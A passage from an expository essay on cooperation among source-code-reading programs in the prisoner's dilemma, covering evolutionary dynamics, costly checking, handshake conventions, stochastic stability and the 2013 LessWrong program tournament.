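It is smallest at the balance point, where u = 7/9 and v = 4/9, and it changes at the rate

dW/dt = 0.2 f [11(u − 7/9)² + 4(v − 4/9)²].

This is positive everywhere except at the balance point. The population therefore never returns to an earlier state, and it moves outwards until at least one type has almost vanished. When there are hardly any DefectBots, the population no longer drifts, and selection pushes it towards CooperateBots. Once CooperateBots are common, DefectBots replace them. A population of nearly all DefectBots stays that way because a rare FairBot earns about 0.8 there, while a DefectBot earns 1.

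So almost every population that contains all three types ends in full defection. The exceptions are the balance point and a single curve of starting points that lead to 10% FairBots and 90% DefectBots, and the slightest disturbance knocks a population off either one. The collapse can come in the first invasion. A population of 75% CooperateBots, 24% FairBots and 1% DefectBots recovers from that invasion if checking is free, but goes to full defection if k = 0.2.

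FairBots can still recover from a bad invasion if enough of them survive. When only FairBots and DefectBots are left, a FairBot earns 1 + 2f − k and a DefectBot earns 1, so the FairBots' share f grows if it is above k/2. For k = 0.2, that share must be above 10%. When checking did not reduce the payoff (k = 0), any share above zero was enough.

### Why finite populations can do better

The same cycle appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, and subtracted a "complexity cost" from tit-for-tat's payoff. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, an average of ten rounds per match and a cost of 0.8. If the cost is subtracted once per match, tit-for-tat players must make up about 10% of a population of defectors to earn more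 than the defectors, the same share that FairBots need when k = 0.2.

Imhof and colleagues simulated this as a Moran process with mutation. The population cycled from defectors to tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors. Defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium of their game, meaning it is the only strategy against which every alternative does worse. They still found that the population, averaged over the long run, can consist entirely of tit-for-tat players.

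The explanation lies in how long each stage of the cycle lasts. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed that when mutations are rare enough, a population spends almost all its time with everyone using the same strategy. A stage lasts a long time if mutants rarely spread through the population and end it. If defection is a strict equilibrium, a lone FairBot is at a disadvantage, but we can't infer from this how often one spreads by chance.

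With k = 0.1, a FairBot mutant in a population of 100 DefectBots starts at a disadvantage and gains an advantage once there are six FairBots. Its descendants take over about 5.1% of the time. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot mutant takes over about 3.4% of the time, so FairBots replace DefectBots more easily than CooperateBots replace FairBots. Populations of CooperateBots don't last long, because a DefectBot mutant takes over 41% of the time.

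Repeating the earlier rare-mutation calculation for different costs gives these shares of the long run for a population of 100:

| Cost per encounter | FairBots | CooperateBots | DefectBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 3% | 76% |

For every positive cost in the table, the replicator equation without mutation leads almost all mixed populations to full defection. The finite population still consists of FairBots most of the time if the cost is 0.1 or less.

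At k = 0.2, FairBots are instead more likely to be replaced than to take over, and a larger population widens the gap. Among 100 DefectBots, a FairBot mutant takes over about 1.8% of the time, since its line must grow to 11 before it has an advantage. Among 1,000 DefectBots, the line must grow to about 100 while shrinking on average, and the chance falls to roughly one in three million. CooperateBots still replace FairBots 6.7% of the time. So chance can restore cooperation from a strict equilibrium only if the population is small or checking reduces payoffs very little.

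*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a 0.013 chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors. There, too, unconditional cooperators then replace the tit-for-tat players, and defectors replace the cooperators. But that model has no penalty for complexity, and unconditional cooperators gain their advantage because tit-for-tat players punish each other's errors.

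A large population can also keep cycling if mutation is frequent enough to affect it continuously. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies. They treated the matches as infinitely long and ignored the first round, so tit-for-tat earns the same payoffs as FairBot and their results apply here. They found that without mutation, defectors take over whenever tit-for-tat has a cost.

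They then allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, such as tit-for-tat into unconditional cooperation. For each of the six possible mutations, stable cycles exist for some combinations of cost and mutation rate, including arbitrarily small ones. In one run, 8% of defectors' offspring mutated into unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat cost 0.04. Defectors were nearly absent except during brief spikes in each cycle.

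In the two cases that Toupo and colleagues describe in detail, mutation keeps a cycling population from spiralling outwards, but a population already close to full defection stays there despite mutation. When every strategy can mutate into every other, the cycle attracts every starting population in some settings. High costs combined with high mutation rates still lead to defection. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that some stable cycle exists for any pattern of mutation, but they checked this only informally, for a few patterns.

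### Checking only when it is worth it

FairBot gives up some payoff to check its opponent in every encounter, even in a population where nobody defects. People don't usually check everyone they deal with, and economists have studied what happens when checking is optional. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that people would want a conscience because some situations require them to commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Someone known to blush when lying will sometimes be embarrassed, but has an advantage wherever others need to trust them.

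If it costs something to find out who blushes, cooperators and defectors can coexist. Suppose that checking a potential partner's type reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.2, and that cooperators are free to deal only with each other. A cooperator who checks earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. One who doesn't check earns 3h on average, where h is the share of cooperators. The two payoffs are equal when h is about 93%. Below that share, all cooperators check, so defectors can deal only with each other and earn 1 point each. Above it, nobody checks and defectors earn more than cooperators. The population therefore moves back towards 93% from either side.

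This mixture is stable, while the one with FairBots is not, because cooperators here change their behaviour as soon as the number of defectors changes. In the FairBot model, a population can check less only if CooperateBots outbreed FairBots, which takes time and overshoots. Partner choice is not essential to this stability. If a program meets opponents at random but checks them only when DefectBots exceed 20% of the population, DefectBots grow when they are below 20% and shrink when they are above it. The population settles at 20% DefectBots, with the program checking about 56% of its opponents. This matches the fraction of cooperative programs that were FairBots at the FairBot model's unstable balance point (45 out of 80).

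But such a program has to know how common DefectBots are, which it can't learn from one opponent's source code. It would need a record of past encounters or some other information about the population.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can choose to pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage them. If Bobble cooperates, the two share a profit of $50,000 equally. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would defect too often for Alice to trust it, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

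Suppose that Bobble shares part of its source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts Bobble blindly otherwise. If she trusts blindly, she gains $25,000 with probability 0.93 and loses $100,000 with probability 0.07, which averages $16,250. If she simulates, she avoids the loss but pays the $7,000, which gives the same average. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. Defecting earns it $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000. Both are better off than they were without simulation.

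As in the FairBot model, the level of defection is the one at which a check saves as much on average as it costs. The probability of defection times the loss from trusting a defector therefore equals the cost of a check. For Alice, this is 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, and for FairBots it is d × 1 = k.

Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates five times out of six because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays her programmer. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still simulate at the same rate, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

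Kovařík and colleagues also prove a more general result. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulating reduces the other player's payoff by a small enough amount, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both. The original equilibrium, in which Bobble mostly defects and Alice walks away, remains. In either equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but that doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it or stay there. For example, the mixture of 45% FairBots, 35% CooperateBots and 20% DefectBots is also an equilibrium in this sense, but it is unstable.

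### PrudentBot's second check

PrudentBot kept CooperateBots rare when reading was free. It makes two checks, though, and the second one has to pay for itself. Let e be the extra cost of finding out what the opponent does against DefectBot. PrudentBot earns T from a CooperateBot where FairBot earns R, and the two earn the same from everyone else. PrudentBot therefore does better than FairBot only if

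(T − R) × c > e.

With the usual payoffs, this means c > e/2. If the second check lowers the payoff by 0.2, as the first does, CooperateBots must make up more than 10% of the population for PrudentBots to increase relative to FairBots. Below that, selection reduces the PrudentBots' share.

This creates another cycle, even without any DefectBots. CooperateBots replace FairBots because they save the cost of checking, PrudentBots replace CooperateBots by exploiting them, and FairBots replace PrudentBots because they make one fewer check. With both costs at 0.2, all three earn 2.8 in a population of about 83% FairBots, 10% CooperateBots and 7% PrudentBots. A DefectBot would earn only 1.4 there, so it could not invade.

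This balance is also unstable, but much less so. Near it, each cycle is only about 12% wider than the last, and CooperateBots must make up roughly half the population before DefectBots can profit from them. With PrudentBots, the population therefore stays near the balance much longer. But as the swings widen, the PrudentBots' share becomes very small in each cycle, and in a finite population the last of them may die out just before the CooperateBots return.

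### Making checks cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the cost of reading is to inspect opponents at random. If a program inspects 60% of its opponents and cooperates with the rest without reading them, its average cost falls from 0.2 to 0.12. A DefectBot in a population of such programs earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is less than the residents' 2.88, so it still cannot invade.

However, at k = 0.2, DefectBots can invade a population of spot-checkers once CooperateBots exceed 12% of it, compared with 47% for FairBots that check everyone. Spot-checkers are also worse at recovering, because they lose a point to every DefectBot they don't inspect. They need a share of about 65% to beat DefectBots, while FairBots need 10%. When defectors are rare, spot-checkers still earn less than CooperateBots, and a mutant that checks 55% of its opponents earns slightly more than one that checks 60%.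 Selection can therefore gradually lower the rate of checking until defectors can invade.

A program could also cache its verdicts. If it checks each opponent's code once and meets that code 20 times, the cost per encounter falls from 0.2 to 0.01. In a population of 100, a CooperateBot mutant then takes over about 1.2% of the time, close to the 1% for a neutral mutant, which has no advantage. In a population of 10,000, it is still about 33 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, because even a very small advantage matters when there is little random drift. Caching therefore helps most in small populations.

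The program must also confirm that its opponent is still running the code it checked earlier. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and relying on a stored verdict gives that party more time to do so. Comparing the full text each time would catch a change, but then even an added comment would require a new check. FairBot's verdicts also depend on how opponents treat FairBot's own code, so a mutant FairBot cannot safely inherit its parent's verdicts unless it has established that opponents treat the two alike.

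Verdicts could also be shared if a trusted certifier inspected each program once and issued a certificate that others could recognise with almost no effort. If the programs that rely on certificates pay for them, CooperateBots still avoid the fee by doing without them. If the inspected program pays, CooperateBots must pay the same fee as FairBots, because FairBots would otherwise defect against them. They then lose their advantage and can spread only by drift. The fee is still wasted in a population of DefectBots, so FairBots need the same minimum share as before to recover.

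Certification makes mistakes more dangerous, however. When a FairBot wrongly trusts a DefectBot after its own inspection, it loses one point in one encounter. If a certifier makes the mistake, the DefectBot and its copies earn 5 points from every program that relies on the certificate, so one false certificate is enough for them to invade. The certifier must also see the code, and the owner may want to keep parts of it private. Kovařík and colleagues give an example where this reluctance is justified. Two partners in a profitable startup would happily cooperate, but one of them has to protect the proceeds with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, the money isn't safe and the partnership never starts.

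The last option is to search less. A program that tries every proof in order of length has far more work to do with each additional character, so a slightly shorter limit saves a great deal of time. DupocBot remains safe from exploitation, but a short limit makes it miss some proofs of cooperation, and a FairBot that predicts this will defect in return. DupocBot loses 2 points in each such failure because it scores 1 instead of 3. Saving 0.1 points per encounter is therefore worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 5% of encounters to fail in this way. If the limit is too short for DupocBot to prove that its own copies cooperate, it behaves like a DefectBot that also loses points for searching.

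Programs that simulate their opponents face a similar trade-off. Raising the grounded FairBot's ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts its nested simulations from 19 to 4 on average, but the program then cooperates with DefectBots one time in five. Ignoring any penalty for computation, the share of the population it needs in order to recover when the rest are DefectBots rises from 2.7% to about 14%.

CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, which takes almost no computation, less than any other check. CooperateBots cannot benefit from skipping this check, because CliqueBots defect against them. When proofs and simulations take a lot of computation, selection may therefore favour programs that recognise partners by how their code is written. Such programs can cooperate only with opponents that use the same test.

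## Competing conventions for recognizing a cooperator

There are many ways for a program to recognise its own kind. One group of programs might compare whole texts, while another looks for an agreed opening line. Each group cooperates internally, but the two groups defect against each other. Such a test is a convention, because it works among the programs that share it and may fail with those that don't. A population that relies on conventions can run into trouble if defectors learn to pass the test. It can also get stuck with a poor test, because the first program to adopt a better one has nobody to cooperate with. (Calculations are again original unless they carry an author's name.)

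### The secret handshake

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes a simple convention of this kind, the "secret handshake". A mutant appears in a population of defectors and gives off a signal without reducing its payoff. It cooperates with anyone who gives the same signal and defects against everyone else. If these handshakers make up a share s of the population, they earn 1 + 2s on average while the defectors earn 1, so the handshakers spread as FairBots do among DefectBots.

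Robson's argument applies to any game with several stable equilibria, some with higher payoffs than others. The handshakers play the old equilibrium against everyone else and the better one among themselves. Once they have taken over, the population stays at the better equilibrium because it is stable too.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperation among handshakers is not stable. A mimic can give the signal and then defect against everyone. It earns 5 from each handshaker and 1 from everyone else, which is more than a handshaker earns in any mixture of the two, so mimics take over and cooperation ends. Robson concluded that the population reaches the better outcome only temporarily, whereas in the repeated game cooperation seemed "ultimately inevitable" by the same argument.

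Once the mimics have won, their signal is useless, but a mutant with a different signal can restart the process. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle with signals that reduce the sender's payoff. They found that as mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average, though the journal version claims only "a positive fraction of the time". In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. A smaller temptation to defect generally led to more cooperation, although in some cases a larger one did.

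If signaling doesn't lower a player's payoff, the results from the earlier sections still apply. In a population of 100, a handshaker's descendants take over from defectors about 10% of the time, and a mimic's take over from handshakers 41% of the time. If both kinds of mutant are equally common, the population cooperates about a fifth of the time. Mimic mutants are likely to be more common, because a small edit turns a handshaker into a mimic, and the population would then cooperate less.

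### When the signal is the whole program

CliqueBot's handshake is its entire source code. A mimic would need to have the same text as a CliqueBot and still defect where a CliqueBot cooperates, which is impossible if the text alone determines what the program does with a given input. Any edit that makes the mimic defect also makes it recognisable, so the second half of Robson's cycle cannot happen.

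This protection depends on comparing everything that affects behaviour. If the members of a clique compare only a shared section of code, a mimic can copy that section and put the defection somewhere else. The clone alliance in the 2020 Darwin Game, a tournament among human-written programs, faced a mimic. If programs can also read a settings file, two programs with identical code can behave differently, so the comparison has to include the file. The code they compare must also be the code that runs.

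The strictness that keeps every other program from infiltrating an established clique also prevents the clique from gradually improving its own code. If an author fixes a bug in one CliqueBot, all the others treat it as a stranger and defect.

### Handshakes that nobody designed

Self-recognition can also evolve without a designer. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a handshake has to be a pattern of opening moves. An evolutionary algorithm trained three finite automata by making random changes and keeping the best performers. Each candidate started as half of a small population and was scored on how often it replaced the other half. The opponents came from a selection of 150 strategies.

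Two of the three automata developed a handshake. TF1 cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates with any opponent that has done the same. Against a copy of itself, TF2 cooperates once, defects twice, and then keeps cooperating. TF3, which was trained with a 1% rate of random errors, has no handshake. It will cooperate with any strategy but stops after a few defections.

Knight and colleagues then put these three and 161 other strategies through contests in populations of 2 to 14, two strategies at a time, with 1,000 runs for each pairing and starting mix. In a population of 14, a single mutant with no advantage would take over 7.1% of the time. The table compares the three automata with Collective Strategy, a human-designed strategy that opens with one cooperation and one defection:

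| Strategy | Handshake | Average chance that a lone invader takes over from it | Its own rank as a lone invader, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | designed | 0.2% | 23 |
| TF1 | evolved | 0.3% | 46 |
| TF2 | evolved | 0.5% | 30 |
| TF3 | none | 4.1% | 16 |

The handshakers are very hard to displace, but TF3 invades better. A handshake that distinguishes a strategy from ordinary cooperators needs at least one defection, and some opponents never cooperate again after one. The best invaders had earlier been trained to maximize their own score, and they usually don't defect first. Knight and colleagues suggest that a strategy with information about how common it was could cooperate widely while rare and switch to a handshake once it was common.

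In a repeated game, a strategy can also keep checking its partner after the handshake. Collective Strategy stops cooperating if its partner later defects, while a similar strategy called Handshake keeps cooperating. In populations of 14, the most successful lone invader took over from Handshake 49% of the time, compared with 8% for the most successful invader against Collective Strategy. Handshake was probably more vulnerable because some strategy happened to open with the right moves and then defected. A one-shot game has no later round in which to catch a mimic, so a strategy must do all its checking before it moves.

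These contests had no mutation, so no handshake had to face a mimic that had evolved to match it. Knight and colleagues also thought random errors might make handshakes unreliable and a different set of strategies might change the rankings. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found some support for the second concern in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They reran that tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat.

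### Counting mutations

If mimics cannot get in, any clique is stable once established, so we can't use the stability tests applied so far to predict which clique a population will end up with. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, 1993) studied finite populations in which mutations never stop, and found that ongoing mutation drastically reduces the number of equilibria that survive in the long run. Peyton Young published a related method the same year.

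The method is to count the simultaneous mutations needed to overturn a population. Suppose that each program mutates with a small probability ε in each period, and that the type with the higher payoff then takes over before the next mutations arrive. If overturning a population takes m simultaneous mutations, the chance of it is roughly proportional to ε^m, so when ε is very small, eleven simultaneous mutations are far less likely than ten. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

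Suppose a population of 20 programs contains DefectBots and two kinds of CliqueBot, A and B, which have different code. Each program meets the other 19. Two CliqueBots of the same kind earn 3 each, and any other two programs earn 1 each.

Two matching mutants are enough to give a clique an advantage in a population of DefectBots. A single A-program earns 1, like everyone else. If there are two, each meets the other once and earns (3 + 18 × 1)/19 = 1.11, while the DefectBots still earn 1.

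Replacing an established clique takes many more mutants. If m of the 20 programs are B-programs and the rest are A-programs, each B-program meets m − 1 of its own kind and each A-program meets 19 − m of its own. The two types tie at m = 10, so B gains an advantage only with at least eleven mutants. A-programs need the same number to replace a clique of B-programs, so neither clique has a long-run advantage.

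Now suppose that B's code has a fault that makes two B-programs defect against each other in one encounter out of ten, so that they earn 2.8 on average. A-programs do better than B-programs when

2(m − 1) > 1.8(19 − m),

where m is the number of A-programs. Ten are now enough, while B-programs still need eleven to displace A-programs:

| Established population | A-mutants needed | B-mutants needed | DefectBot mutants needed |
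|---|---|---|---|
| A-programs | – | 11 | 19 |
| B-programs | 10 | – | 19 |
| DefectBots | 2 | 2 | – |

DefectBots never earn more than a clique. Nineteen of them only bring about a tie with the last remaining CliqueBot, after which luck decides.

Young's method compares the three states by adding up the mutations needed to reach each one from the other two. Reaching A takes 10 mutations from B and 2 from DefectBots, a total of 12. The total for B is 11 + 2 = 13. The total for DefectBots is 10 + 19 = 29, because the route with the fewest mutations goes from B to A and then from A to DefectBots. A has the lowest total, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

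In a large population, A-programs need a share of 1.8/(2 + 1.8), or 47%, to displace B-programs. If B-programs earned only 2 among themselves, A-programs would still need a third of the population. Even much better code does little for a rare mutant, which earns 1 in almost every interaction because it hardly ever meets a copy of itself.

### How long the better code takes

The long run can be very long. If each program has a 1% chance per period of mutating into an A-program, ten or more will do so in the same period about once in 600 trillion periods. At one period per second, that is around 19 million years. In a population of DefectBots, two or more would mutate into A-programs in the same period about once a minute. The population would quickly form some clique and then keep it for any practical length of time, even if the clique's code was faulty.

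Larger populations take even longer to change. With 100 programs, A needs 48 mutants to displace B, and B needs 53 to displace A. The wider gap favors A more strongly in the long run, but 48 simultaneous mutations would take around 10^67 periods to occur.

A new clique can also grow through luck in copying, without every member arising by mutation. In the Moran process with 20 programs, a single A-mutant takes over from B-programs about once in 730 attempts. At one such mutation per hundred copies, this happens about every 73,000 copies, a short time for software. But the preference for better code is weaker when cliques spread this way. A B-mutant takes over from A-programs about once in 1,700 attempts, so if both mutations are equally common, a population switching between the two cliques uses A only about 70% of the time.

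With 100 programs, the Moran process favours A about 99% of the time, but only one A-mutant in roughly 190 billion succeeds. Small populations adopt the better code fairly often but sometimes switch back, whereas large populations rarely adopt it but would hardly ever switch back.

Mutation rates can also reverse the result if they depend on which clique dominates. Suppose programs mutate 1% of the time in a population of A but only 0.4% of the time in a population of B, which could happen if nobody maintained the B-programs. With 20 programs and no randomness in copying, the faulty B-clique then lasts about 90 times as long as the A-clique, even though fewer mutants can overturn it.

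All these calculations assume that mutations are independent. If ten authors agree to switch their programs to A at the same time, the switch doesn't depend on chance.

### Learning by imitation

*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) gives another account of how a better convention spreads. In each period of its model, one randomly chosen player reconsiders its strategy. The player usually adopts the best-performing strategy in use. With a small probability, it copies another player at random, regardless of how well that player is doing. Much more rarely, it picks a strategy at random from a fixed list, which is the only way for a new strategy to enter the population.

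A new strategy therefore has to appear only once, and random copying can then spread it. In the example with 20 programs, replacing the faulty B-clique takes one innovation and nine random copies, while replacing the better clique with the B-clique takes one innovation and ten copies. The better clique still has the advantage, but it no longer needs ten independent mutations to take over.

Levine and Pesendorfer prove that a strategy will prevail if it wins every pairwise contest, meaning that it earns more than its rival in any mixture of the two in which it makes up at least half the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, CliqueBot does this against both DefectBot and CooperateBot. In even mixtures, CliqueBots earn 2 to the DefectBots' 1, and 4 to the CooperateBots' 1.5.

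If players can recognise their own strategy with certainty, the model predicts full cooperation in the long run. Several equally good cliques may differ only in irrelevant details, and each then prevails for a share of the time. The population usually uses one code at a time and occasionally moves to another after a short period of conflict, so lock-in is not permanent. The faulty B-clique loses its share because in an even mixture with A it earns 1.9 and A earns 2.

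Pairwise contests don't show how a third strategy can help another invade. Suppose some programs, called supporters, cooperate with DefectBots and defect against CliqueBots. In an even mixture of CliqueBots and supporters, a DefectBot would average 3 and a CliqueBot only 2, so DefectBots could invade if supporters were common. Levine and Pesendorfer argue that this doesn't affect the long run, because supporters do badly themselves and disappear before anyone discovers that defecting would score higher. Their argument is reasonable if new strategies arrive one at a time, but less so if many arrive together.

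The proofs require a single innovation to be less likely than every player changing strategy through random copying. If there are 20 players and one in ten decisions is a random copy, an innovation has to be rarer than about one in 10^20 decisions. The theorem also concerns the limit as these probabilities approach zero, so it gives no estimate of how soon cooperation will appear. Populations that regularly receive new programs are far from this limit.

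Certain recognition is just as important to the result. Levine and Pesendorfer also study players who receive a noisy signal about whether their opponent uses the same strategy. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 3, and that the signal is correct with probability p. Their formula implies that players cooperate after a "same" signal only if

(2p − 1) × 3 > 1,

which means that p must be above two thirds. With p = 0.9, they cooperate in nine encounters out of ten and earn 1.8 on average, compared with 2 under full cooperation. They still punish each other after a "different" signal even when everyone uses the same strategy, because this response is what helps the strategy defeat its rivals while both are common. In some versions with a costly hostile action, the long-run outcome is even worse than if everyone simply ignored the signals. The 2007 journal version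 of *the evolution of cooperation through imitation* reports that more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes.

Robson's mimic also fits this model. If one strategy on the list is indistinguishable from every other and always takes the action that requires the least sacrifice, cooperation disappears in the long run. Comparing complete source code rules out such a strategy, but comparing only a signal or part of the code does not.

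### Cooperating across designs

The barrier between A and B exists because their members earn only 1 when they meet. Programs that test behaviour avoid this barrier. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that DUPOC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a fourth design, CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), all cooperate with one another. CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, which is a weaker condition than DUPOC's.

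CIMCIC can easily verify that if it cooperates, the grounded FairBot will too, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates at random or copies CIMCIC's move. If DUPOC finds a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, and so the grounded FairBot does too. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. These different designs cooperate because, in both pairings, the grounded FairBot behaves much like a copy of its opponent.

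Any two of the four designs cooperate if ε is at most two thirds and θ is at most 1 − ε, where θ is how reliably an opponent must defect against DefectBot to pass PrudentBot's second test. The proofs assume unlimited searches, so cooperation could still fail under a short proof limit.

A population of defectors can shift to cooperation more easily when different kinds of cooperators recognize each other. Two CliqueBot mutants cooperate only if they have the same code. If a hundred codes are equally likely, the second mutant matches the first one time in a hundred. But a DUPOC and a grounded FairBot cooperate immediately, and with ε = 0.05 each earns more than any of the 18 DefectBots around them.

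It also removes most of the lock-in. Suppose a faulty FairBot fails in a tenth of its encounters with any FairBot, and both sides earn 1 when it does. A better FairBot, which fails only with the faulty ones, earns 2.8 when it is the only one and more once there are two. In a population of 20, its descendants take over about 6% of the time, compared with 0.14% for the better clique. An author can therefore improve a FairBot without first persuading half the population to switch.

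PrudentBots and grounded FairBots can still fail to cooperate with each other if θ is too high, as in the earlier example with ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.99. When the two meet, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.2, while the grounded FairBot averages 0.95. In a population of 20, ten PrudentBots can displace the FairBots, but it takes eleven FairBots to displace the PrudentBots. Counting mutations therefore favours the PrudentBot convention because it does better against outsiders, even though both types earn 3 among themselves.

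Compatibility doesn't help FairBots get into an established clique, because CliqueBots defect against all four designs. Getting in still takes 11 outsiders out of 20, although they can be any mixture of compatible programs. FairBots also cooperate with CooperateBots, so a population that can easily adopt better designs remains open to the naive cooperators that let defectors in.

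## The LessWrong tournaments of 2013 and 2014

All the programs discussed above work as defined. In two contests on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, people had to write programs that really ran, and to guess what other people would send in. Neither contest let successful programs multiply, but the published scores are detailed enough to estimate what would have happened if they had. (The calculations from those scores are original.)

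### The 2013 contest

Alex Mennen organised the first contest and published the results as *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to read and run another. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It played one round against every other entry but did not play a copy of itself. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars.

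When two programs both cooperated, each got 2 points, and when both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got 0. A program's total was therefore twice the number of opponents that cooperated with it, plus the number of times it defected. If all 21 entries had cooperated with each other, each would have scored 40.

None did. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36, and all three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. A commenter later reran the whole contest 100 times. The table gives both results for the entries discussed here:

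| Entrant | What the program did | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | flipped a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | flipped a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | meant to mimic; in fact always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| BloodyShrimp | mimicked, with a trap for other mimics | 34 | 34.4 |
| Quinn | defected against all but CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
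| Three entrants | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |
| nshepperd | simulated, but often crashed | 25 | 26.6 |
| HonoreDB | tested against DefectBot, then mimicked | 23 | 26.4 |

### Mimics that expected other mimics

Before the deadline, an entrant called So8res publicly urged others to submit what he called MimicBots of rank N:

```
Mimic(rank, opponent):
    if rank = 0:  return C
    otherwise:    return opponent(Mimic with rank − 1)
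```

A mimic of rank 10 runs the opponent against a mimic of rank 9 and copies the result. When two mimics meet, the rank drops with each simulation until the chain ends, and they cooperate as two grounded FairBots do. To exploit a mimic of rank 10, a program has to cooperate with rank 9 and defect against rank 10. This doesn't work against other ranks, and So8res therefore advised people to choose different ranks, preferably at random. Another commenter in the same discussion posted a mimic that stops with a small probability at each level. Oesterheld later analysed this program as the ε-grounded FairBot.

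So8res acknowledged that mimics waste points on CooperateBots, but doubted that anyone was mad enough to submit one. Three people submitted CooperateBots. One of them had built a mock tournament from the strategies under discussion and found that CooperateBot did well because many of the other strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot.

BloodyShrimp wrote a program to exploit So8res's followers. A mimic that draws its rank at random can leave the random draw out of the copies it simulates, so the length of its code changes after the first step. BloodyShrimp's program defected if it detected such a change and otherwise behaved as a mimic. Few such opponents entered, and the check mostly caught simpler programs that ran a single test, like the example Mennen had given in the rules, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot.

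Selbram also expected a field full of mimics. The program was a mimic that also checked whether its opponent could properly reproduce its own source code, which a real mimic must do to pass copies of itself to its simulations. The check was supposed to exclude CooperateBots, random programs and anything else that didn't really simulate its opponents, but it excluded every opponent, so the program defected in all 20 of its games. Its 34 points imply that seven opponents cooperated with it anyway, five of which would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

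Nshepperd started from PrudentBot's two tests but dropped the second, which checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, because he expected programs like the one in Mennen's example to punish him for defecting against CooperateBot. He later regretted this because the field included three CooperateBots, but a bug did more harm. His program had its own version of Scheme's `eval` command, which runs a piece of text as code, and it crashed whenever the program it was simulating also used `eval`, as most programs that simulate their opponents do.

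### Timeouts and traps for simulators

Running an opponent's program is risky because it may not stop. The four largest entries, which included selbram's, BloodyShrimp's and nshepperd's, each ran a timer alongside the simulation so that they could abandon it and return a move before the ten seconds ran out. HonoreDB's program had no such safeguard.

Mennen had tried to make it pointless to cause timeouts. A program that failed to answer got the payoff it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got what it would have got if the program had defected. So a defector whose opponent timed out earned 1, the same as from mutual defection. But the opponent earned 0 instead of 1, and lowering a rival's score could still help a program win the contest's single prize.

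Quinn's program took advantage of this. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that ran it twice would run out of time. Quinn reasoned that an opponent careful enough to run it twice would defect anyway, so the delay might as well take a point off that opponent's score. This may have been a mistake against HonoreDB's program, which timed out against Quinn's. HonoreDB's program had cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone, so Quinn's might have earned 3 points instead of 1 by answering promptly.

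Entrants also thought of tricks that nobody used. One considered writing a program that would loop forever whenever the opponent's code was very short, since a short opponent was probably a test case inside somebody's simulation. After the contest, nshepperd noticed that the test environment let a simulated program redefine basic commands such as `if` for the program simulating it, which might have let the simulated program force the simulator to cooperate. A program can defend itself by running the opponent inside a complete interpreter of its own, but one commenter noted that this takes a lot of resources, especially the programmer's time.

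### Why the random programs did well

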